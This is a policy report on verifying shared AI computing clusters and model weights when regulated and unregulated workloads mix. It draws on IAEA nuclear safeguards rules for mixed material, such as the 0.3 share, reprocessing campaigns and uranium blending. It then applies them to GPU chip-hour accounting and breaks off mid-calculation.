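# Oversight of shared AI compute and model weights when regulated and unregulated uses mix

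## Shared computing clusters, model weights and mixed use

An AI model consists of numbers, called weights, that a computer has learned from data, and the software that runs them. Developers of advanced models need thousands of specialised processors working together to produce and use these weights, and the processors are often in buildings shared with other firms. Governments and researchers who want outside checks on advanced AI have therefore looked to the processors, which an inspector can count, and to the files that hold the weights.

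Oversight is harder when regulated and unregulated computing share facilities. One building may house both, and a single processor may switch between them within a day. If oversight covers only the regulated part, the operator can move regulated work to the unregulated part. If it covers the whole building, it includes customers whose work is unregulated. Nuclear inspectors have had rules for this kind of mixing since the 1960s, but the question is largely open for AI.

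### Chips, clusters and workloads

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the calculations used to train and run AI, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common type is the GPU, which was first developed for computer graphics. A node is a single computer containing several chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as a group of linked nodes that can work together, and a workload as a computational task, such as training a model. The most advanced models need tens of thousands of chips. Some developers own their chips, but most rent them from cloud providers, a market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate outside China, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

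The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. What a cluster can perform follows from four quantities:

C = N × p × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, u is the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice, and t is the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. Analysts often state the capacity of a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

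During training, the cluster runs large amounts of text or other data through the model and gradually adjusts the model's numbers, called weights. Serving the model to users, called inference, uses the weights to compute answers without changing them. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese developer, published figures for its model DeepSeek-V3 that allow a rough comparison of the two. The model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are used to process each token (a word or piece of a word), and its main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per active weight per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Two thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their peak would take about seven weeks to do this.

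By the same rule, inference takes about two FLOP per active weight per token, so the model would have to process roughly 44 trillion tokens for its users before serving it had used as much computation as training it. A service with many users can process about that many. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI computing already went into inference, and they cite an older estimate by Amazon's cloud arm that inference made up 90% of its own workload.

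### Why a chip can change its purpose

Training and inference differ in duration and in the traffic between chips, but both rely on the same matrix multiplications, so an operator can switch a chip from one to the other by loading a different program. DeepSeek reported in February 2025, in an account of its own service republished by the vendor Atlas Cloud, that all nodes serve users at the daytime peak and some move to research and training when demand falls at night. *BOA Constrictor* (2026), a paper on renting chips economically, mentions two scheduling systems, Aryl and Lyra, that enlarge the pool for training by borrowing idle inference chips.

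The change can be much quicker than that. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *TIDE* that many systems use the same chips for the attempts, which are inference, and for the learning, switching between the two within every step. In one of their tests, on eight H200 chips, the slowest attempt took 157 seconds, so the chips changed roles within minutes. Switching took between 0.2% and 3.6% of the running time. A rule that covered training and exempted inference would be hard to apply even to this single job, which involves both.

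Little stops an operator from using a training cluster to serve users, but hardware set up to serve users is not always suitable for training. Training needs more memory than inference. In one set-up that Jacob and colleagues tested, each of eight chips ran its own copy of the model for inference, while training required the chips to work in pairs. The largest training runs also depend on very fast links among thousands of chips, so scattered nodes that serve users well cannot simply become a training cluster. Heim and colleagues regard a request for tens of thousands of chips with such links as a sign that the customer means to train a model.

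Cost gives operators a reason to share clusters. *DeepShare* (2026) profiles a university cluster of 219 GPUs, divided by its managers into 12 virtual clusters with fixed monthly quotas. Demand varied by the hour, and over one week the chips ran at an average of 19.8% of their computing capacity, while bursts of work exhausted individual groups' quotas. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a looser division on an academic cluster, where some models hold their chips permanently and others load when a user requests them, then release their chips when idle. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that even a system with one tenant swung between training peaks and idle periods, and suggests admitting lighter jobs from others if the operator can keep them isolated.

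Records of this sharing give inspectors limited information. A cloud provider knows from its billing how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but Heim and colleagues point out that it ordinarily cannot see the customer's code or data. *OmniPilot* (2026) similarly observes that the logs of standard scheduling software show how a job occupied a chip but not what the job was.

### Why weights are harder to keep track of

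At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, which a network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about nine minutes. The recipient gets the product of the whole training run without having paid for it, and the sender keeps the original. Sastry and colleagues class trained models among "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods", meaning that one person's use of them takes nothing away from another's. Chips differ because computing time used by one job is unavailable to every other job. Copying weights also leaves nothing missing, unlike removing chips from a data hall.

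Model weights need chips to run, so controlling hardware provides a weak check on stolen or undeclared copies. One node of eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to load all of DeepSeek-V3, and is far easier to hide than a training cluster. Serving millions of people would take many more nodes.

### Two meanings of "safeguarded"

In nuclear affairs, safeguards are obligations, and an outside body verifies compliance with them. For instance, The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief* explains that a state that signs the standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency must allow inspections of its declared nuclear facilities. AI companies usually use the word for technical measures on a model in use, such as training it to refuse certain requests, adding classifiers that screen for misuse, or limiting access. Keeping "safeguarded" for outside verification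 and calling the technical measures "deployment protections" avoids confusion.

Verification here involves an operator, which runs the cluster and must show compliance, and a verifier, which checks the operator's claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into establishing that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. Mixed use makes both tasks harder because the operator can easily attribute chips that the declared work does not account for to an unsafeguarded workload running alongside it.

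Inspectors could confirm every month that no training run on a cluster exceeds an agreed size, while the operator uses the same cluster to serve a model that will answer any request, however dangerous. The cluster would then be safeguarded even though the model has no deployment protections. Baker and colleagues similarly warn that proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations does not show whether the limit addresses the danger that prompted it.

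Commercial models in late 2026 are mostly in the opposite position. The large developers fit them with refusal training and classifiers, but outside checking is still mainly a promise. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September that included independent audits. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports an early December White House statement that the signatories would hire an external auditor by the end of that month and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Even when the auditors start work, a company that has hired its own auditor under a voluntary pledge will not be safeguarded in the nuclear sense, because it has no binding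 duty for anyone to verify.

### Three typical mixed pools

A pool is a set of AI chips or stored model weights that has several users or purposes. It is mixed when only part of it is safeguarded.

A commercial cloud would be the most familiar example of mixed use. Heim and colleagues describe a customer base that runs from individuals and small firms to large corporations and government agencies, very few of whom could build a frontier model. One customer's training run might require outside verification while several thousand other customers, including a hospital and a chain of shops, use the rest of the cluster. The requirement could apply to that one job, to the chips the customer has rented, or to everything the provider could have lent it. Heim and colleagues favour the narrow approach, in which providers look closely at very large workloads and ignore the rest. American export policy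 has tended towards the broader one. According to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, a licensing rule in preparation in November 2026 would depend on whether a foreign data centre is able to supply computing to firms from restricted countries. These approaches leave open whether one regulated customer should bring the others under oversight, and whether that oversight should continue after the customer leaves.

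A national facility with both civilian and military users raises a different problem. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union are all paying for public AI computing, and it would be natural for a state to run defence work on machines it already owns. Heim and colleagues mention that some commercial providers also hold classified government data. A defence ministry will not let foreign inspectors examine its workloads, and may not want to admit that it has any at the facility. The verifier can then inspect only the civilian part, and it is unclear what it can conclude from that if the operator can move chips to the military part overnight and bring them back before the next visit.

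An episode from 2026 suggests how a dispute over mixed use might go. After drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March, Iranian state media claimed that the sites had also supported American and Israeli military activity. Independent en Español's *Estadounidenses difunden la ubicación de centros de datos de IA* adds that nobody had independently verified military use of the facilities. Banks and other businesses in the region did depend on them.

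A pool can also consist of weights. A developer may offer the same weights to the general public with classifiers that block help with cyberattacks, and to vetted security firms with those classifiers relaxed. Some developers already sell models in roughly this way. Both offers can use identical weights because classifiers and access limits don't change them. Refusal training does change the weights, so a version trained to refuse different requests is strictly a second set derived from the first. The pool becomes mixed once an outside body verifies one offer and not the other. It is then unclear whether oversight should cover every copy of the weights and every product that uses them, or only the version that the verifier examined. Tests of the public version provide little evidence of what the same weights will do without the classifiers.

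### No inspections yet

No international agreement in force in early December 2026 places AI clusters under inspection. On AI, summits between Trump and China's president Xi Jinping in May and September produced an agreement to improve communication about its risks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two agreed at their November meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed that month, concerns supply chain security and sets up working groups (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). A French-led declaration, open to companies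 as well as states, promises information sharing and early warning of serious incidents, but it is non-binding, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* None of these agreements, as reported, gives anyone the right to enter a data centre or examine a workload.

Most of the literature on overseeing shared clusters consists of proposals that depend on unfinished equipment. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they review still need to be built or seriously tested. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) considers what this would mean for a treaty to pause training. He expects that if states signed one now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, and that the centres could turn back on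 only once verification tools worked. On that view, an operator's unregulated customers would lose their computing along with the regulated ones, because nobody could yet tell their workloads apart.

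## How nuclear safeguards treat mixed material

In the 1960s a country could buy uranium abroad on a promise of peaceful use, load it into a reactor alongside its own uranium, and take out plutonium that came from both. Nobody could sort that plutonium by origin, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to decide in advance how much of it inspectors would track. Its rules are in *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/66. The rules bind a state only when it signs an agreement that incorporates them.

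Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that keeps the chain reaction going in most reactors. Enrichment raises that to between 3% and 5% for fuel in most power stations and to around 90% for weapons. In the reactor, some of the remaining uranium absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which can also be used in a weapon once a reprocessing plant has separated it from the used fuel. The safeguards rules measure mixtures by their "fissionable isotopes". An addendum, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964), defines these as uranium-233, uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

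### What comes under safeguards

Safeguards under INFCIRC/66 apply only to particular supplies and plants, not to a country's whole nuclear programme. Paragraph 19 covers material that the IAEA supplied for one of its projects, that the parties to a supply arrangement between states submitted to safeguards, or that a state submitted unilaterally. It also covers whatever a safeguarded plant produces, processes or uses. If a state processes its own uranium in a safeguarded fuel factory, that uranium therefore comes under safeguards.

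Safeguards also pass from nuclear material to what is made with it. Paragraph 19(e) covers anything "produced in or by the use of safeguarded nuclear material", and because the product is then safeguarded too, the chain continues. If a state puts plutonium from safeguarded fuel into a second reactor, the plutonium that the second reactor makes with it is also subject to safeguards. The IAEA's first system, set out in *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), covered only the first generation of produced material. The IAEA's 1964 addendum extended coverage to all later generations for large reactors. AI models derived from other models raise the same question of how many generations the rules should cover.

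Some plants are themselves under safeguards, because they came from the IAEA or a state submitted them, and everything inside them is safeguarded. Other plants are subject to inspection procedures only because they hold some safeguarded material. INFCIRC/66's special rules on mixtures are for this second group, since plants in the first have no unsafeguarded material to mix.

Material can also leave safeguards. If a state's own uranium is under safeguards only because it was used in a safeguarded reactor, paragraph 26(b) ends those safeguards once the uranium has left the reactor and the state has separated out the plutonium produced in it. The plutonium stays under safeguards.

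### Small quantities and substitutes

If a state asks, the IAEA must exempt from safeguards up to 1 kg of special fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and 20 tonnes each of thorium and heavily depleted uranium. Enriched uranium counts for less than its full weight. Below 20% enrichment, paragraph 21 of the IAEA rules multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment, so 80 kg of uranium enriched to 5% uses up the whole 1 kg allowance. Paragraph 22 adds exemptions for reactors that make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year and for reactors with a heat output below 3 megawatts.

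The allowances for material apply to a country's whole stock at any one time, so a government cannot increase its allowance by dividing material among many sites. Reactors exempt for their low output may not exceed 6 megawatts in total in any country.

A state can free larger amounts of safeguarded material by substitution. Under paragraph 26(d), it may place other material of the same element under safeguards instead, if the IAEA agrees. The substitute must contain at least the same weight of fissionable isotopes, at a similar or higher concentration. For example, a state that wanted to free 400 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, which contains 20 kg of uranium-235, could offer another 400 kg at 5%, or 25 kg at 80%. It could not offer 2.8 tonnes of natural uranium, which also contains 20 kg of uranium-235 but at a much lower concentration. The only exception to the same-element rule is that the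 IAEA may accept plutonium in place of the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to no more than 5%.

The exchange can be temporary. When a state sends used fuel for reprocessing, paragraph 25 lets it suspend safeguards on the plutonium inside for up to six months. In return, it must place under safeguards uranium enriched to at least 90%, containing as much uranium-235 by weight as there is plutonium in the fuel. This uranium is about as useful to a weapon-maker as the plutonium it replaces. When the reprocessing ends or the six months run out, safeguards resume on the plutonium and end on the uranium.

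This approach works because atoms of uranium-235 are interchangeable. The IAEA makes sure that the exchange does not increase the state's unsafeguarded stock, rather than tracking particular atoms. The IAEA's 1961 system already included a form of this rule. It suspended safeguards on material sent away for processing if a party to the arrangement placed at least an equal amount under safeguards.

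### Reactors and the 0.3 share

Paragraph 23 deals with a reactor that is not under safeguards itself but burns some safeguarded fuel. Neutrons from one fuel rod convert uranium in its neighbours, so it makes little sense to ask which rod produced which atom of plutonium. Read literally, "by the use of safeguarded nuclear material" could cover everything such a reactor makes, even with very little safeguarded fuel in it. The paragraph is accordingly an exemption from that wide cover. It uses the ratio

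r = F_s / F

where F_s is the quantity of fissionable isotopes in the safeguarded material and F is the quantity of all fissionable isotopes in the reactor. If r is below 0.3, the fraction r of the new material comes under safeguards and the state has the rest free. At 0.3 or above the exemption falls away, and safeguards cover all of it.

Suppose a reactor makes 50 kg of plutonium between refuelings. Safeguards cover 10 kg if the ratio is 0.2, 14.5 kg if it is 0.29, and all 50 kg if it is 0.30. An operator who wants plutonium free of inspection therefore has a reason to keep the ratio just below 0.30.

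The IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965), the official English text of the 1965 system, requires a new calculation whenever the operator changes the reactor's fuel loading, and treats the ratio as constant until the next change. The ratio actually drifts as the fuel burns, but treating it as constant spares inspectors from tracking the drift and gives both sides a fixed number they can calculate from the loading records.

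### Where 0.3 came from

Paragraph 35 of the 1961 system had instead put all the plutonium from an otherwise unsafeguarded reactor under safeguards if the safeguarded fuel let the reactor run at more than 200% of the power it could reach without that fuel. Applying this rule meant working out how the reactor would have performed without the safeguarded fuel. Many reactors could not sustain a chain reaction with part of their fuel missing, so a modest amount of safeguarded fuel might trigger the rule, while a much larger amount might not in a reactor with fuel to spare.

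The 1961 rules applied only to reactors below 100 megawatts of heat, and the IAEA soon needed rules for power stations. According to the IAEA's 1963 bulletin, experts from Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States met in Vienna in February 1963 under Gunnar Randers of Norway. A majority of the group agreed on new provisions, including the 0.3 ratio. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved them provisionally in June 1963 and adopted them in February 1964.

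Neither the bulletin nor the IAEA addendum gives a reason for the figure of 0.3. The addendum describes the new rule as an interpretation of the 200% test, but that description is a stretch. If power were simply proportional to fissionable content, doubling the power would correspond to a share of one half, so 0.3 would be considerably stricter. The report of the working group that reviewed the whole system for 1965 might explain more, but its circulation was restricted, according to the IAEA text of that year. A fair guess is that the figure was a compromise among governments, as none of these documents derives it from physics or an estimate of risk.

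The IAEA also adjusted the rule between 1964 and 1965. Under the 1964 addendum, safeguards covered everything only if the ratio was "greater than 0.3", so a reactor at exactly 0.3 still got the proportional treatment, which it lost in 1965. The addendum used estimated averages over a period fixed in each agreement, so a state could offset months with a high safeguarded share against months with a low one. The 1965 rule prevented this by requiring a new calculation at every change of fuel.

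### One reprocessing campaign at a time

A reprocessing plant chops up used fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the uranium and plutonium chemically. If fuel from two sources goes into the same tank, it becomes a single solution with no physical boundary between the two. Annex I of the IAEA rules, added in 1966, handles this by defining a campaign as the period between two successive wash-outs of the plant's processing equipment. A wash-out gives inspectors a physical starting point, because any material that comes out afterwards must come from material put in since the wash-out.

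Paragraph 6 of the annex applies only if the state and the IAEA agree to use it and the plant itself is not safeguarded. While safeguarded fuel is in storage, inspectors inspect only the storage area. Once the operator moves any of it into the plant, inspectors are to measure and sample it separately from the unsafeguarded material where possible, and as early as they can. Where separate measurement, sampling or processing is impossible, all the material in that campaign comes under the safeguards procedures. At the end of the campaign, the state and the IAEA agree which part of the output will stay under safeguards, allowing for processing losses. Inspections of the plant end when it no longer contains safeguarded material.

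This rule has no threshold. One safeguarded fuel assembly that the operator cannot process separately is enough to open the whole campaign to inspection. The obligation that remains after the campaign is much narrower. If safeguarded fuel makes up a fifth of a campaign, inspectors may follow all of the material while the campaign runs, but most of the output could then be released from safeguards. The annex has no formula for how much must stay under safeguards and leaves the amount to negotiation, although the obvious choice is an amount that matches the safeguarded fuel that went in.

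A state can keep inspectors away from its military fuel by washing out the reprocessing equipment and running that fuel on its own, though this loses some production. The rule therefore encourages the state to keep military fuel separate but does not require it.

If a plant is under safeguards only because of the material it contains, the number of inspections depends on how fast safeguarded material arrives, not on the plant's total capacity. Annex II, which the IAEA added in 1968 for plants that convert uranium and make fuel, has similar provisions. The state must announce in advance when the plant will handle safeguarded batches, so that inspectors can be there. Annex II differs in that, where a plant cannot keep materials apart, its procedures cover any material that contains safeguarded material, without reference to a campaign.

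In its 2006 plan for separating civil from military nuclear facilities, India offered to accept safeguards in "campaign" mode at its Tarapur reprocessing plant after 2010, which suggests that at least one government thought the campaign rule workable. The offer is weaker evidence than a record of inspections would be, and it does not show how well inspectors can verify a plant that they leave between campaigns. The IAEA reviews a plant's design before safeguarded material first arrives and before significant modifications, which helps a little with verification.

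### Blending uranium

Fuel makers sometimes blend uranium of different enrichments to reach the level they need, and afterwards nobody can tell the two supplies apart. The state must notify the IAEA far enough ahead for inspectors to watch the blending or obtain other evidence of it. Under paragraph 11 of Annex II, the whole blend stays under safeguards if the safeguarded component contributes at least 30% of the blend's fissionable isotopes and the blending raises the concentration of fissionable isotopes in the unsafeguarded material. Both conditions must hold, and the IAEA's Spanish edition, *Sistema de salvaguardias del Organismo (1965, ampliado provisionalmente en 1966 y 1968)* (1968), also joins them with "and". The reactor rule, by contrast, depends only on the share.

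In all other cases of uranium blended with uranium, only part of the blend need stay under safeguards. To fix the size of that part, the IAEA rules count in effective kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is

E = m × e²

where m is the weight in kilograms and e the enrichment as a fraction. Less enriched uranium has small fixed multipliers, and plutonium counts at its full weight. Squaring the enrichment makes dilute uranium count for very little: it takes 400 kg at 5% to make one effective kilogram, although those 400 kg contain 20 kg of uranium-235. INFCIRC/66 does not explain the weighting, but it fits the amount of further enrichment that low-enriched uranium would need before anyone could use it in a weapon.

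The safeguarded part of the blend must contain at least as many effective kilograms and at least as many fissionable atoms as the safeguarded uranium had before blending. If the whole blend has fewer effective kilograms than that uranium had, all of it stays under safeguards.

Suppose first that a plant blends 400 kg of safeguarded uranium at 5% with 600 kg of unsafeguarded uranium at 4%:

Safeguarded uranium-235: 400 × 0.05 = 20 kg

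Unsafeguarded uranium-235: 600 × 0.04 = 24 kg

Safeguarded share: 20 / 44 = 0.45

The blend weighs 1,000 kg. Its safeguarded share is above 0.3, and blending has raised the enrichment of the state's own uranium from 4% to 4.4%. All 1,000 kg are therefore under safeguards, including 600 kg that were not under safeguards before the blending.

Now let the plant blend only 100 kg of safeguarded uranium at 5% with 900 kg of unsafeguarded uranium at 4%. The safeguarded uranium-235 weighs 5 kg out of 41 kg, a share of 0.12, and the blend has an enrichment of 4.1%. The share is too small for the whole-blend rule, so the effective-kilogram formula applies:

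Before blending: 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 effective kilograms

In each kilogram of the blend: 0.041² = 0.001681 effective kilograms

Amount to stay under safeguards: 0.25 / 0.001681 ≈ 149 kg

Matching the uranium-235 atom for atom would have kept only 122 kg under safeguards. The squaring adds another 27 kg, because a state that dilutes safeguarded uranium must make up for the lower quality with a larger quantity. The state began with 900 kg free of safeguards and ends with about 851 kg.

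The condition about concentration makes a large difference when the state's own uranium is the more enriched. If the roles in the first example are reversed, so that the 600 kg at 4% are safeguarded and the 400 kg at 5% are not, the safeguarded share rises to 24/44, or 0.55. The whole-blend rule still does not apply, because blending has diluted the unsafeguarded uranium from 5% to 4.4%. The effective-kilogram formula would keep 496 kg under safeguards, but that amount contains fewer atoms of uranium-235 than the safeguarded supply did, so the atom count is used instead and gives 545 kg. The condition probably exists because safeguarded material has not improved the state's uranium in such a case. Elsewhere, INFCIRC/66 defines "improved" partly as a rise in the concentration of fissionable isotopes, and attaches consequences to it.

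A share below 0.3 does not always keep the rest of a blend out of safeguards either. If a plant blends 10 kg of safeguarded uranium at 90% into 1,000 kg of unsafeguarded uranium at 3%, the share is only 0.23. But the whole blend stays under safeguards, because it counts as only about 1.5 effective kilograms, while the original 10 kg counted as 8.1.

| Safeguarded uranium | Unsafeguarded uranium | Safeguarded share | Enrichment of the blend | Blend under safeguards |
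|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 kg at 5% | 600 kg at 4% | 0.45 | 4.4% | all 1,000 kg |
| 100 kg at 5% | 900 kg at 4% | 0.12 | 4.1% | 149 kg |
| 600 kg at 4% | 400 kg at 5% | 0.55 | 4.4% | 545 kg |
| 10 kg at 90% | 1,000 kg at 3% | 0.23 | 3.9% | all 1,010 kg |

Like the reactor rule, the blending rule has a sudden jump. For a 1,000 kg blend of safeguarded uranium at 5% and unsafeguarded uranium at 4%, the share reaches 0.3 when the safeguarded component weighs about 255 kg. Just below that weight, the formula keeps about 353 kg under safeguards, while just above it all 1,000 kg stay under safeguards. A plant manager with some choice over the recipe could therefore free about 650 kg of uranium from safeguards by using one kilogram less of the safeguarded uranium.

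The rules use the same method for blends of plutonium with plutonium, but with the plutonium's fissionable fraction instead of enrichment. When a plant blends uranium with plutonium, the whole blend stays under safeguards until the plant separates the two elements. Safeguards then continue on whichever element was safeguarded at the start. Because chemists can separate uranium from plutonium, no share of the blend has to stand in for the original material.

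### From particular supplies to whole countries

These rules applied only to what a state had placed under safeguards. *IAEA and International Safeguards*, a 1977 study for the US Office of Technology Assessment, points out that a state could run an undeclared plant of its own entirely outside the system. India had declared some facilities, which the IAEA safeguarded, but the plutonium for its first nuclear test came from facilities that were not under IAEA safeguards.

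The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since March 1970, changed the basis for safeguards. Its Article III, reproduced in the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, commits each member state without nuclear weapons to accepting IAEA safeguards. The IAEA wrote a second template for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, published in 1972. VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification, lists it in *International agreements* under its more common name, the Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement. An agreement of this type covers all source and special fissionable material in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities, wherever the material came from.

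For most countries, this removed the problem of mixing. A state with no unsafeguarded peaceful material has nothing to blend with its safeguarded uranium, so its inspectors don't need the 0.3 ratio. The older rules remained in use for states outside the treaty. An IAEA statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute lists India, Israel and Pakistan as the three states with INFCIRC/66-type agreements in force at the end of 2006.

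A comprehensive safeguards agreement did not guarantee that all of a state's nuclear material was actually under safeguards. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) observes that the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War exposed the limits of the system. Iraq had signed a comprehensive agreement but ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at the Tuwaitha research centre, where IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors. The IAEA responded with a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to places where a state has declared no nuclear material.

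Agreements under INFCIRC/66 forbid the use of safeguarded items for any military purpose. The comprehensive agreements under INFCIRC/153 forbid only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, so a state may still use uranium to power a warship. Because a navy will not let inspectors into a submarine's reactor, paragraph 14 allows the state to take the material out of safeguards for as long as the military activity lasts. A defence ministry might similarly withdraw chips from a shared AI cluster.

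A state that wants to use nuclear material outside safeguards must first tell the IAEA about the planned activity. It must make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are off, and that the activity breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes. A supplier can therefore prevent such use of the uranium it sells by making peaceful use a condition of the sale. The state and the IAEA then agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity, for instance when used submarine fuel goes to a civilian reprocessing plant.

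The IAEA's consent covers timing, procedures and reporting, but it does not include approving the military activity or give inspectors a right to classified information about it. While the fuel is in use, the IAEA relies on the state's figures and its promise, because it cannot check either inside the submarine. Critics have long called this a loophole, since some naval reactors run on uranium enriched enough for a weapon. No state used paragraph 14 in its first fifty years. Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have since opened talks with the IAEA on such arrangements.

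## Applying the nuclear mixing rules to computing capacity

No known AI proposal adopts the 0.3 ratio or the reprocessing campaign from the nuclear rules. Applying them to a cluster of chips is still useful because it shows the choices that anyone drafting an AI agreement would have to make.

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips runs some regulated work, meaning jobs that an agreement requires the operator to open to a verifier. In 30 days the cluster supplies 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours, and regulated work uses 2.16 million of these, or 30%. The customers using the other 5.04 million chip-hours have no such obligation.

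Five possible rules would treat those customers differently. A contact rule covers the whole cluster if any regulated work runs on it. A share threshold covers the whole cluster once regulated work reaches a set fraction of the total. A proportional rule covers only a fraction of the output, equal to the regulated share of the work. A substitution rule lets the operator offer equivalent computing for inspection instead. A campaign rule covers the whole cluster, but only while regulated work is running.

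### What to count, and over how long

A verifier could count chips, chip-hours or operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes the computing power available to a customer at one moment from the work the customer has done over a period. The first measure suits a cap on what a provider may supply, and the second suits a limit on training runs. A provider that does not measure operations can estimate them from billed chip-hours and an assumed utilisation, or from power consumption.

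These units can give very different shares for the same month. If the regulated work ran on 3,000 chips throughout, its share is 30% every day. If it ran on all 10,000 chips for nine days, it used the same 2.16 million chip-hours, but a daily count of chips gives 100% for nine days and zero for the other 21. Counting operations changes the picture again. Suppose the regulated work is training at 40% of peak speed and everything else is inference at 10%:

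(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.63

Regulated work then accounts for 63% of the operations but only 30% of the chip-hours. An operator who wanted to stay below a threshold would argue for measuring use in chip-hours.

The accounting period matters just as much. If the operator does the regulated work in one month and none in the next two, its share over the quarter is 10%. The IAEA recalculated its reactor ratio whenever the operator changed the fuel loading, but chips can change jobs within minutes, so applying that rule unchanged would mean recalculating throughout the day.

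Some governments already count computing capacity. In China, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators report every quarter, officials convert the capacity of all processor types to a theoretical peak in a single number format, and random inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms. These figures measure what the machines could do, not how they were used. India faced a similar choice of unit when it planned to separate its civil and military reactors. In *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), India's Ministry of External Affairs argued that the number of reactors and the share of installed capacity both mattered, because Indian reactors were small. India offered to put 14 of 22 thermal power reactors under safeguards, which would raise the safeguarded share of thermal capacity from 19% to 65%.

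Nuclear inspectors avoid depending on one measure. For reactors, the IAEA rules set the maximum number of routine inspections by the largest of three amounts: the material present, the material passing through in a year, or the most the reactor could produce in a year. A safeguards glossary held by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, likewise defines a facility's inventory as the larger of its stock and its throughput. For the example cluster of 10,000 H100s, the largest figure would be potential output, which is about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at peak speed, regardless of actual use.

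### Covering the whole cluster

A contact rule is the easiest to state. The verifier only has to determine whether any regulated job ran during the 30 days, and a single regulated chip-hour would make the other 7,199,999 chip-hours subject to inspection. Operators would probably turn regulated customers away or give them a separate building. The closest nuclear precedent is the reprocessing campaign in which the operator cannot keep safeguarded fuel separate from other fuel.

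Proximity to strategic work can also keep a facility out of inspection. India's plan excluded from its civilian list any facility inside a larger hub of strategic significance, even one that did no strategic work itself. A government with a military tenant in a shared cluster might similarly withdraw the whole cluster from inspection.

With a share threshold of 30%, the example cluster is just covered, and all 7.2 million chip-hours are open to the verifier. Now the operator adds 1,000 chips for unregulated customers:

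Capacity: 11,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.92 million chip-hours

Regulated share: 2.16 / 7.92 = 27%

The operator is doing the same amount of regulated work as before, but the unregulated customers are no longer covered, and one extra chip would have been enough to cause this. If the rule counts available chip-hours, the new chips can stand idle, and if it counts only hours in use, the operator can run filler jobs on them. A reactor operator can also lower the nuclear ratio by adding unsafeguarded fuel, but a reactor core has limited room, while a cluster can grow as long as its owner can pay for chips and electricity.

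Splitting the work has the same effect, because the regulated work would make up 10% of each cluster if it were spread over three clusters of 10,000 chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers a threshold in GPU-hours per quarter for each customer and notes that customers could evade it by using several providers, who would probably need to share information. Baker and colleagues add that developers are increasingly successful at training across many smaller clusters.

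The more serious fault of a share threshold is that the share says very little about what the rest of the cluster could do. At the peak speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier for an H100, the 7,000 chips' worth of unregulated capacity could perform

7,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

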